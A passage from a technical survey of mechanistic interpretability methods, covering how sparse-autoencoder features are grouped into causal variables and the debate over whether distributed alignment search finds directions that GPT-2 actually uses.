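Grouping would be unnecessary if features and concepts matched one to one. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by writing twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". The transcoder had no single "say 'during'" feature that was active on all twelve, and each relevant feature was active on only some of them. This fault, known as feature splitting, got worse as the transcoder got larger.

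The differences between split features often don't matter for a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave a smaller research model the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Three features fired on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter mattered here, and all three features promoted the same later features, so the researchers treated them as one unit.

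On a different prompt, the same three features might need to be separate. A group built from one prompt can also be incomplete, because an attribution graph shows only the features active on that prompt. A "say 'during'" group built this way would miss any members that fire only on other prompts, so suppressing it might work on the original prompt and do nothing on the next. If the high-level variable is supposed to work on every input, its group has to include all the features that can carry it on any input. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that splitting makes it difficult to study how well their mechanisms generalise across prompts.

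A related fault, feature absorption, leaves gaps in general features. For example, a feature that seems to represent US cities may fire for all of them except New York and Los Angeles, because more specific features for those two cities fire instead. A researcher who used the general feature alone as the variable "this is a US city" would get the wrong value for New York, and suppressing the feature would have no effect on inputs about New York.

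Adding the New York feature to the group fills this gap but can create another problem, because that feature represents both "this is a US city" and "this is New York". If the high-level model has separate variables for the type of place and its name, the feature would need to be in both variables' groups, but groups in a constructive abstraction can't overlap. The researcher would have to merge the two variables or change the features.

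Hand-made groups sometimes contain features that fit the group's label on only one prompt. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues made a group that included features for other celebrities and a feature that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They kept such features if one of their meanings was relevant to the prompt. This is reasonable for explaining a single answer, but the group can't be relied on to represent Michael Jordan on other prompts.

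### Meaning, firing and effect

Features can belong together because they have similar meanings, because they fire on the same inputs, or because they affect later computation in the same way. These similarities often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but only the features' effects determine whether a group can be treated as a causal variable.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) grouped features by meaning. They used GPT-5 mini to write a short description of each feature in an attribution graph of Gemma-2-2B, and then to sort the descriptions into named groups. Each description was based on five text examples and the words the feature most promotes and suppresses. This cost about five cents for a small graph, whereas the same work takes a researcher one to two hours.

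In a test comparing these automatic groups with hand-made ones, a language model read a description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one feature that came from the group. It chose correctly 81% of the time for the automatic groups (when the pipeline used only the 50 most influential features) and 67% for the hand-made ones. This test gives the automatic groups an advantage, since a language model formed them from the same kind of description. On a test that used the original texts instead of feature descriptions, both kinds of group scored 82%.

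Patel and colleagues also made 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. Their method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of them. Setting that group's activations to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. So grouping by meaning can find causally relevant features, at least on this well-studied task. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that other researchers had found, probably because features with similar descriptions can do different things with the digits.

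Features that fire together don't always have the same effect. Two features may fire on the same words while one raises the probability of "Austin" and the other lowers it. If their effects are equal and opposite, suppressing both leaves the answer unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. The split features for "during" have a similar effect on the output but fire on different prompts, so grouping features by when they fire would separate them.

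Grouping features by effect can also give wrong groups if it relies on a single answer. "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "Austin", so a method based on this answer alone would merge them. Testing the features on a question about a different state, or about something other than a capital, would show that their effects differ.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines causes and effects. For each unit, it estimates how much every word in the prompt contributed to the unit's activation and how much the unit contributed to each likely next word. Suppose two units have similarity $p$ in what activates them and $q$ in what they do to the output. After replacing any negative value with zero, their overall similarity on that prompt is the harmonic mean

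$$\frac{2pq}{p + q},$$

or zero if both are zero. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, this gives 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If $q$ is negative, the result is 0 however similar the causes are. The method averages these values over prompts and then clusters the units.

Arora and colleagues tried this on individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about state capitals. With 16 groups, 0.1% of pairs of neurons in the same group had opposite effects on every answer considered, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method. But the groups were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was only 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. This score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the nearest other group. The effects were also estimated from gradients, which describe small changes, so the estimates may be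 wrong for large ones.

### Probe prompting

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by where they fire on a few related sentences. A language model first picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similar sentences about them. The method then records where each feature fires most strongly in each sentence.

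Measuring a feature's activations on new sentences can reveal what it does when the original prompt is misleading. The method labelled one feature in the Dallas graph "Say (capital)" because, on the new sentences, it fired on "is", "the" and "as", usually just before "capital". It fired most strongly on the "the" before "capital city". In the original prompt, the feature fired weakly on "is", so it might have seemed to represent that word.

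Fixed rules give each feature one of four roles. A feature that fires most strongly on the same content word in at least 80% of the sentences represents that word. A feature that peaks on several related words represents a broader concept, and one whose activity spreads across the sentence represents a relationship. A feature outside the first few layers that peaks on words such as "is" or "the" near a content word is given the role of promoting the content word. Features with the same role and name form a group.

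The Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B had 1,182 features, and the method put 458 of them into eight groups. A public hand-made version had 21 features in five groups. The automatic groups carried 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer, compared with 30% for the hand-made ones.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to change one answer into another. To change the answer from Indiana's capital to Minnesota's, for example, they suppressed Indiana's features and amplified Minnesota's. They did this on prompts about US cities, fictional characters, commercial products and paintings. For each pair, they tried every combination of three kinds of group: the item in the prompt (such as a city), the intermediate step (the state) and the answer (the capital). If the standard intervention strength failed, they searched for one that worked.

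They compared the results with two baselines. The first replaced the labelled features with the same number of random features from the same layers. The second used the most influential features in the graph, regardless of label, adding them until their combined influence matched that of the labelled features. The second baseline is more useful because it tests whether the groups work only by changing influential features. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the intended new answer.

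| Task | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Influence-matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The labels clearly pick out features that matter for the answer, but these scores don't establish that those features form a variable for the intermediate step. A swap counted as a success if any combination worked, including those that amplified the answer's own features. Amplifying features that promote "Sacramento" could make a model output "Sacramento" even if it never represented California. Birardi and Paulo excluded all features in the labelled groups from the random baseline, so it couldn't succeed this way. The influence-matched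 baseline could include such features, so its low scores are better evidence for the labels.

The success rates also depend on choosing the combination and strength separately for each pair. For instance, using only the intermediate and answer groups worked 14 to 33 percentage points more often than using all three kinds. Setting a variable in a causal model to a chosen value should have a predictable effect, without a search for a setting that gives the desired answer.

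They also compared the automatic groups with hand-made ones, which existed only for the Dallas graph, so they started from each of the other 49 states and tried to change the answer to "Austin". The automatic Dallas groups succeeded for 40 states and the hand-made ones for 38, too small a difference to favour either. No random set succeeded, and the influence-matched approach succeeded for only 6 states, even with about 100 features. The hand-made groups did almost as well with far fewer features, so most of the 458 features in the automatic groups may add little to this effect.

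In three of the four tasks, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they rarely produced the new answer. Suppressing the answer "Austin" is therefore poor evidence that a group represents Texas. Changing the answer to the right alternative is better evidence, which is a reason to give more weight to the Sacramento result than to the suppression results in Haiku.

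Birardi and Paulo didn't compare their groups with those from other clustering methods or measure how much the results depend on the thresholds in their rules. All four tasks involve recalling facts in two steps, so the method may not work as well on other kinds of prompts.

### Grouping by optimal transport

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares features by the contexts in which they fire. Two features that never fire together can still be close if their contexts are similar, and they may come from different layers.

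The method finds the places in a large body of text where each feature is most active. It describes each place by the model's activations there, joined together from all layers, and gives it a weight proportional to the feature's activation. The weights for each feature add up to 1. The distance between features $f$ and $g$ is the lowest cost of turning one set of weights into the other:

$$D(f, g) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, c(z_p, z_q).$$

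Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the amount of weight moved from context $p$ of $f$ to context $q$ of $g$, and $c(z_p, z_q)$ is the cost of moving one unit between them, which is low if the contexts are similar. Suppose $f$ puts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two contexts, $g$ puts 0.5 on each, and the cost of moving a unit between the contexts is 4. Moving 0.3 from the first context to the second makes $f$'s weights match $g$'s, so the distance is $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$. PLOT also used optimal transport, but it compared neurons by their effects on the output instead of the contexts in which they are active.

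Cao and colleagues then cluster the features in a graph using these distances. They tested the method on 200 graphs from Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small, reducing 50 features to 5 groups or 200 features to 20. A language model described what half of the features in each group had in common, then tried to pick out the other half from a mixture that included features from other groups. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

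| How the method compares features | Gemma, 50 to 5 | GPT-2, 50 to 5 | Gemma, 200 to 20 | GPT-2, 200 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts, using optimal transport | 60.5 | 68.8 | 64.0 | 73.7 |
| Angle between feature directions | 51.9 | 69.0 | 55.2 | 71.8 |
| Distance between feature directions | 54.9 | 55.7 | 62.0 | 72.0 |
| A language model's judgement | 58.2 | 65.4 | – | – |
| Estimated effects of features on each other | 50.3 | 63.9 | 52.7 | 65.4 |

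Optimal transport did best in three of the four settings and tied in the other, but with 200 features it was only about two points ahead of the next-best method on both models. The language model couldn't group the larger graphs because they didn't fit into its input.

Cao and colleagues also prove that sampling errors won't change a feature's group if the errors are small compared with the gap between its best and second-best match. This stability doesn't make the groups causal. Their compression test doesn't change the groups' activations, so a group could get a perfect score even if its members had opposite effects. The method based on estimated effects scored lowest on Gemma, possibly because the test rewards groups with a shared meaning.

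On the Dallas prompt, the method found groups similar to the hand-made ones. Cao and colleagues describe a path from Dallas and Texas through features for government and US courts to "Austin". Replacing these groups with those for another state would help test whether they are causal variables.

### Changes of coordinates that preserve groups

Even if a researcher has found a correct group of features for Texas, retraining the autoencoder may produce features that divide the same information differently. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) studies which changes of this kind preserve the groups' causal meaning. It calls the groups "blocks" and treats each feature as one coordinate.

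Earlier theorems showed that some methods can recover each block as a whole without determining the coordinates inside it. One training run might store a two-dimensional concept as $(a, b)$ and another as $(a + b, a - b)$. Each pair can be computed from the other, but setting the first coordinate to 0 makes $a = 0$ in the first run and $a + b = 0$ in the second. Setting the whole block means the same thing in both runs, provided the researcher converts the value from one run's coordinates to the other's.

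The paper's main result starts from a deterministic causal model whose variables are divided into blocks, and an invertible map $T$ that gives every state a new description. An abstraction remains constructive under $T$ if each high-level variable still depends on a single block, and if holding an old block at fixed values corresponds to holding the new block at fixed values.

Two kinds of change are always safe. A map $D$ may change the coordinates inside each block in any invertible way, as long as it doesn't use information from other blocks. A permutation $\sigma$ may then move coordinates to new positions, provided each new position allows the same values and the researcher keeps track of where each block went. Zaghw and colleagues prove that $T$ preserves every constructive abstraction built on the blocks exactly when it has the form

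$$T = \sigma \circ D,$$

meaning $D$ followed by $\sigma$. This is the largest class of maps with that guarantee, so any other invertible map breaks at least one of the abstractions. The proof uses the high-level model that keeps the complete value of every block. Because this model loses no information about any block, mixing blocks always breaks it.

Their simplest example of a harmful map has two yes/no variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each in its own block. The high-level model just copies them, so $Z_1 = x_1$ and $Z_2 = x_2$. The new coordinates are

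$$T(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 \oplus x_2,\; x_2),$$

where $\oplus$ (exclusive or, or XOR) gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. The map loses no information, because applying it twice restores the original values.

| Old coordinates $(x_1, x_2)$ | New coordinates $(y_1, y_2)$ | New coordinates after setting $x_1$ to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
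| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Computing $Z_1$ now requires both new coordinates, since $x_1 = y_1 \oplus y_2$. When $y_1 = 1$, $x_1$ is 1 if $y_2 = 0$ and 0 if $y_2 = 1$. Computing $Z_2$ also requires $y_2$, so the two variables can't have separate groups.

Setting $x_1$ to 0 holds one variable constant in the old coordinates. In the new coordinates, it means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$ (last column of the table), so the value of $y_1$ depends on the input. The two models still agree if the experimenter copies the value this way, so the abstraction is still exact, but it is no longer constructive.

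A map outside the safe class doesn't necessarily damage every abstraction. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with four yes/no variables in two blocks, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_3, x_4\}$. The high-level model records only whether the two values in each block differ, so $Z_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $Z_2 = x_3 \oplus x_4$. The map

$$T_+(x) = (x_1 \oplus x_3,\; x_2 \oplus x_3,\; x_3,\; x_4)$$

mixes $x_3$ into both coordinates of the first block. But adding the same value to both doesn't change whether they differ. $Z_1$ is still $y_1 \oplus y_2$, and $Z_2$ is still $y_3 \oplus y_4$, so each variable can be read from its own block.

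Zaghw and colleagues conclude that $T_+$ preserves this abstraction, but strictly speaking, part of the requirement still fails. Holding $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 0 corresponds to setting $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal to $y_3$ rather than to fixed values. If the features don't affect one another, this makes no practical difference. The pair $(y_1, y_2)$ becomes either (0, 0) or (1, 1), and both give $Z_1 = 0$, so an experimenter could hold $y_1$ and $y_2$ at 0 instead.

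### Transferring an edit between autoencoders

Zaghw and colleagues also ran a small experiment with artificial data. Each observation combined two independent parts. The first depended on a concept value $s_1$ and a nuisance value $u_1$, and the second on $s_2$ and $u_2$. The high-level model had a variable for each concept and none for the nuisance values.

They trained a reference autoencoder and ten others on these observations. All eleven were additive rather than sparse, meaning that each decoded two blocks of two coordinates separately and added the results. The researchers excluded six that did not reconstruct the data accurately enough, leaving the reference and four others.

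To change $s_1$, they used labelled examples to find which block of the reference autoencoder encoded it and how to read its value. Because the block also encodes $u_1$, many settings of the block give the same value of $s_1$. Among those that gave the new value, they chose the one closest to the original. They then translated the edited block into the coordinates of each of the other four autoencoders, using maps fitted to how the reference autoencoder and that autoencoder represent the same observations.

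Because the researchers had generated the data, they could compare each edited output with the exact observation that would result from changing only $s_1$ or $s_2$. The normalised squared error was about 0.007 in the reference autoencoder and between 0.009 and 0.012 after transfer. Reconstruction without edits already had an error of 0.007 to 0.008, so editing and transferring a block added little error. The demonstration is convincing, but the setting was favourable because the autoencoders' structure matched the way the researchers had generated the data.

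The theorem assumes that the blocks and the abstraction are already correct, so it can't show that a group of features represents Texas. It also assumes an invertible map between the descriptions it compares. Two sparse autoencoders of different sizes may not have such a map between them, since each loses some information about the activations, and a feature in the smaller one may split into several in the larger one. Absorption can also violate the assumption about blocks. If the New York feature carries both the type of place and the name of the city, those two variables don't have separate blocks, and changing coordinates inside blocks can't create them.

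## Indirect object identification: subspaces that pass the test by an unused route

A high IIA doesn't establish that a network normally uses a learned direction, and this limit also applies to the subspaces found in Alpaca. Much of the debate about this problem concerns one task, indirect object identification.

### The task and its position variable

A language model should continue the text "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana", because Kristi is the giver and the receiver must be the other person. GPT-2 small gets about 91% of such prompts right.

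Wang and colleagues (2023) had already worked out roughly how GPT-2 identifies the indirect object. At each word, GPT-2 keeps a running total called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other words, and an MLP, a small network that works on one word at a time. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name (first or second) into the residual stream at the last word. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little.

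The high-level variable is the position of the repeated name. To test it, an experimenter can use the prompt above as the base and "Kristi and Juana found a mango. Kristi gave it to" as the source. The model answers "Juana" to both. In the base, the repeated name comes second, so the model picks the first name. In the source, the repeated name comes first, so the model picks the second. If the experimenter copies only the position from the source into the base, the model should pick the base's second name, "Kristi", which is the wrong answer to both prompts. Swapping a group that carries only the final answer would leave the output as "Juana", so that group would fail the test.

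### A toy network with a dormant route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can pass this kind of test by using a route that is normally inactive. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden neurons:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The neuron $h_1$ holds $x$ but does not affect the output, so it is causally disconnected. The neuron $h_2$ would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 on every input, so it is dormant. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output.

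Now take a base with $x = 1$ and a source with $x = 3$, and swap along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$. The base activations $(1, 0, 1)$ have a component of $1/\sqrt 2$ along $v$, and the source activations $(3, 0, 3)$ have a component of $3/\sqrt 2$. The swap adds the difference, $\sqrt 2$, times $v$, which is $(1, 1, 0)$. The result is $h = (2, 1, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, just as if $v$ represented $x$. In general, a swap from $x'$ into $x$ gives

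$$h = \left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\ \frac{x' - x}{2},\ x\right), \qquad \text{output} = (x' - x) + x = x',$$

so this direction has an IIA of 100% over all pairs. Other swaps between the same two inputs show where the effect comes from.

| What the experimenter swaps | $h$ afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
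| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| The direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ | (2, −1, 1) | −1 |

Swapping both $h_1$ and $h_2$ between the two inputs doesn't change the output, but swapping only their component along one direction, $v$, changes it completely. This direction combines $h_1$, which differs between the inputs, with $h_2$, which the network uses to compute its output. Swapping along $v$ therefore turns the difference in $h_1$ into a change in $h_2$ that never happens in an ordinary run.

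The same thing can happen in any layer with a disconnected direction $u$ and a dormant direction $d$ that are perpendicular and have length 1. If $\delta$ is the difference between source and base along $u$, swapping along $(u + d)/\sqrt 2$ adds

$$\tfrac12\,\delta\,(u + d)$$

to the base activations. Only the part along $d$ affects the output. Makelov and colleagues prove that equal shares of $u$ and $d$ make this part as large as possible. (A swap can also mislead by joining two directions that are both in normal use, as happens with the carry digit in addition.)

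### The same pattern in GPT-2 small

The MLP in layer 8 has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a matrix turns their activations into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on anything later. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, and the perpendicular dimensions, which do have an effect, form its row space. In the toy network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ correspond to the MLP, and $h_3$ corresponds to the residual stream, which carries the position signal past the MLP.

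Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last word. They tested the directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not in the training data. Their main measure was the percentage by which a swap reduced the difference between GPT-2's scores (logits) for the two names. This difference is the logarithm of the odds between the names. Before any swap, it averages about 3.5 in favour of the right name, or odds of about 33 to 1. A drop of 100% would make the two names equally likely, and a larger drop would favour the repeated name.

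| What the experimenters swapped | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

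Swapping the direction in the MLP cuts GPT-2's preference for the right name nearly in half, taking the odds from 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. Yet swapping the entire MLP layer, which contains that direction, makes GPT-2 slightly more confident in the right name. Most of the direction's effect also disappears without its null-space part, which can't affect the output by itself. The null-space part and the rest of the direction have similar lengths (0.65 and 0.75), as the theory predicts for this kind of direction. The null-space part distinguishes the two name orders much more clearly than the rest does.

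The direction in the residual stream does much better, keeping nearly all of its effect when the researchers remove the part that the name-copying heads don't read. It is also similar to the direction that most affects those heads' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. So DAS can find a direction that the network uses, but whether it does depends partly on where the researcher runs it.

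Makelov and colleagues expect to find misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal along with everything else in the residual stream, so its hidden activations will usually differ with it, including in the null space. Its output matrix can also write in nearly any direction, so some setting of its neurons would imitate the signal. Neither condition requires the MLP to have learned anything about the task. To check this, the researchers ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. They found a direction with an even larger effect than the original one. This is strong evidence that the effect says more about where the MLP is than about what it does. (Language models whose weights are all random raise a related problem on this task.)

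Their second experiment tested factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. For pairs of facts such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, DAS found MLP directions along which a swap changed one answer to the other. As before, swapping the whole MLP had a negligible effect, and so did swapping along the direction with its null-space part removed. They show that a swap along a DAS direction is nearly equivalent to a common way of editing a fact by changing a layer's weights. This would explain why those edits can succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

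### Does it matter that a direction uses the null space?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions exist but object to calling them illusions. Inputs usually cause some variation along directions that later layers ignore, so a good variable can have a null-space part.

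Wu and colleagues illustrate this with $h_3$, which everyone agrees carries the signal in the toy network. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, is the sum of $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which has no effect on the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. They calculate that swapping along $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ alone keeps only 20% of the effect. With a base of 1 and a source of 3, the output would be 1.4 instead of 3, so $h_3$ would also be illusory by this test.

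The 20% figure, however, depends on using the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ without rescaling it. Its length is about 0.45, and swapping along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the swap gives $h = (1, 0.8, 1.4)$ and an output of 3, so $h_3$ keeps its full effect. Wu and colleagues mistakenly say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss even larger.

This doesn't make the null-space test work in the toy network. The row-space part of the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ points the same way as the row-space part of $h_3$, so the misleading direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling. Without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, more than $h_3$ does. The test therefore can't distinguish the two in this network, and Wu and colleagues' broader point is right. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where the row space has 768 dimensions instead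 of one and different directions can have different row-space parts, but a large null-space part is still only a warning sign.

The formal definition of abstraction doesn't exclude the misleading direction either. After a change of coordinates that makes $v$ an axis, fixing that coordinate at its value for input $a$ gives the output $a - x + x = a$. The direction therefore satisfies the definition of a constructive abstraction exactly, with everything else in the leftover group. Wu and colleagues describe the toy network as a case of multiple abstractions, since the same function can be written as $x$ or as $x - x + x$. Makelov and colleagues show that other coordinates can reverse the roles, so that $v$ looks like the normal route, but they argue that in a real model such a change would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. Attention heads and MLPs seem to do different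 kinds of work, so mixing them would probably complicate explanations.

Wu and colleagues also question whether DAS found anything in the MLP. Its IIA of 4% is far below GPT-2's accuracy of over 90%, and they interpret this as a failure to find relevant structure. They add that the drop in preference can mislead, because lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a drop of about 50%. That criticism of the measure is fair in general, but it doesn't apply to this experiment, where the odds in favor of the right name started at about 33 to 1.

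A low IIA for one component is also weak evidence that the component does nothing. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They found that the attention heads of layer 8 add most of the position signal, but each head scored 0% alone, and the two most important heads scored less than 20% together. A component that contributes part of a signal can therefore have an IIA of zero, so Makelov and colleagues preferred a measure that registers partial effects.

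The objections to the factual-recall experiment are more convincing. DAS learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, and each direction was tested on the pair it was learned from. In the corresponding high-level model, the network just returns the source's answer, so we learn almost nothing about how the network recalls facts. These directions would probably not work for other facts.

The two groups agree about what these swaps do and disagree mainly about what the MLP does in ordinary runs. It might not use the position signal, or it might contain two signals that cancel out, like the directions $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$ in the toy network. Swapping the whole MLP can't distinguish these possibilities. Makelov and colleagues admit that they lack a definition of the true explanation and that some attention heads partly cancel each other. But they think it unlikely that strong signals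 would cancel almost exactly in so many MLPs, and the random-weights experiment supports them. Researchers can control GPT-2's answer through this direction, but there is little reason to believe that GPT-2 normally uses it to choose a name.

### Activations that the network never produces

The swap along $v$ creates the state $(2, 1, 1)$, which no input to the toy network produces, but this alone does not invalidate the swap. Swapping $h_3$ also creates a state that no input produces, $(1, 0, 3)$, because $h_1$ and $h_3$ are always equal in ordinary runs. That state is harmless because no later part of the network uses $h_1$.

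Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such departures are very hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle because it is $r\sqrt 2$ from the origin. For nearly any other shape, except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes, some swap of coordinates gives a point outside the natural region. They also measured clear departures in language models for three common methods, including Boundless DAS and sparse autoencoders.

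They call a departure harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. Whether it does harm also depends on the claim being made. A change in the null space doesn't affect a claim about a layer's output, but it could invalidate a claim about what individual neurons contribute.

Their example of a hidden pathway is a small network that labels an input "A" if any of three units is active. The third unit computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ and is active only if the result is positive, which never happens on natural inputs. The experimenter takes the average difference between the two classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adds it to a class-B state, $(0, 0, 1, 0)$, which gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The third unit now has a value of 0.5 and the other two stay at zero, so the network outputs "A" because of a unit that is never active for real members of that class.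 The same change works properly on the other class-B state, $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, where it activates a unit that real members of class A also use.

The researchers suggest checking the altered state by moving it to the nearest average of natural class-A states. When they do this in the first case, the network no longer outputs "A". But the nearest average is the midpoint between the two natural class-A states, which the network doesn't classify as A either. Failing this check therefore isn't conclusive, because averages of natural states can themselves be unnatural.

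A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context value that can push it towards a third answer, C. On natural inputs, the network answers "C" only when this value exceeds 1.25, but after the misleading change the threshold drops to 0.75. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would see the predicted answer every time and miss the difference.

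To reduce these risks, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS for moving activations away from natural ones. For each swap, they average natural activations in which the high-level variables have the intended values, then penalise the swapped activation's distance from that average. In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty reduced departures from natural activations without lowering IIA. On artificial data, DAS trained with only a version of this penalty worked better on new classes than DAS trained on the outputs. But the penalty treats harmless and harmful departures alike, and smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways. Grant and colleagues offer no general way to tell which departures are harmful. A basic obstacle, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, is that nobody knows which swaps in a real network succeed for the right reason.

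### Comparing a learned direction with the whole state

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes a simpler check that doesn't require knowing which activations are natural. It compares the effect of every learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place. The whole-state swap involves no training, so its effect depends only on what the network computes there.

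They explain why a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $w$ measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. For small changes, swapping along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

If we divide the space into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of swapping the whole state. One direction can exceed this total only if the others together push the output back. The largest effect that any single direction can have is

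$$\tfrac12\big(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big),$$

which is more than the whole-state effect unless $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way.

For $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the toy network, $\Delta = (2, 0)$ and $w = (0, 2)$. The whole-state effect is 0, and the largest single-direction effect is 2, which the misleading direction achieves. Over all three hidden neurons, the whole-state effect is 2, and the largest single-direction effect is about 4.2. Choosing the direction that maximizes the output would therefore give an output of about 5.2, although the high-level model predicts 3.

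The cross-entropy loss that DAS normally uses has a similar bias. It keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, even if the network would never be that confident on the source input. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the result on 90 tasks in 14 language models, using the last state before the output. Swapping that entire state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. They found 1,124 cases where a single direction could exceed this effect. The DAS direction exceeded it in 1,096 of them, and its typical effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, the typical error was 3%. This is strong evidence that the excess comes mostly from the objective.

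Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this problem. On indirect object identification with two names, the effect was too large in all 13 cases the researchers tested with new templates. Following Makelov and colleagues' advice to search in bottlenecks such as the residual stream doesn't help either, because the last state before the output is also a bottleneck.

In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state swap at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one film review, for example, swapping a direction at the word "cherished" moved the answer 86% as far as replacing the whole input would, while swapping the whole state at that word moved it about 10% as far. Much of the extra effect arises because later words attend more to the altered state. Holding the attention patterns fixed removed 89% of the direction's effect in this example and 58% of the total extra effect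 over all locations.

At 4,300 locations, DAS had a significant effect but swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of the DAS effects at these locations were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. But a researcher who looked only for locations where DAS works would wrongly include them in the network's normal route.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check that needs at most five forward runs for each test pair at a location:

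1. Swap the whole state at the same location, by itself and together with one other part of the sentence. The second swap can reveal an effect that depends on both places.
2. Report the learned effect as a ratio to the larger of the two whole-state effects, and don't treat any excess as extra evidence for the variable.
3. If the whole-state effect is not above zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that location.

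They also advise repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed, to see how much of its effect depends on changes in attention.

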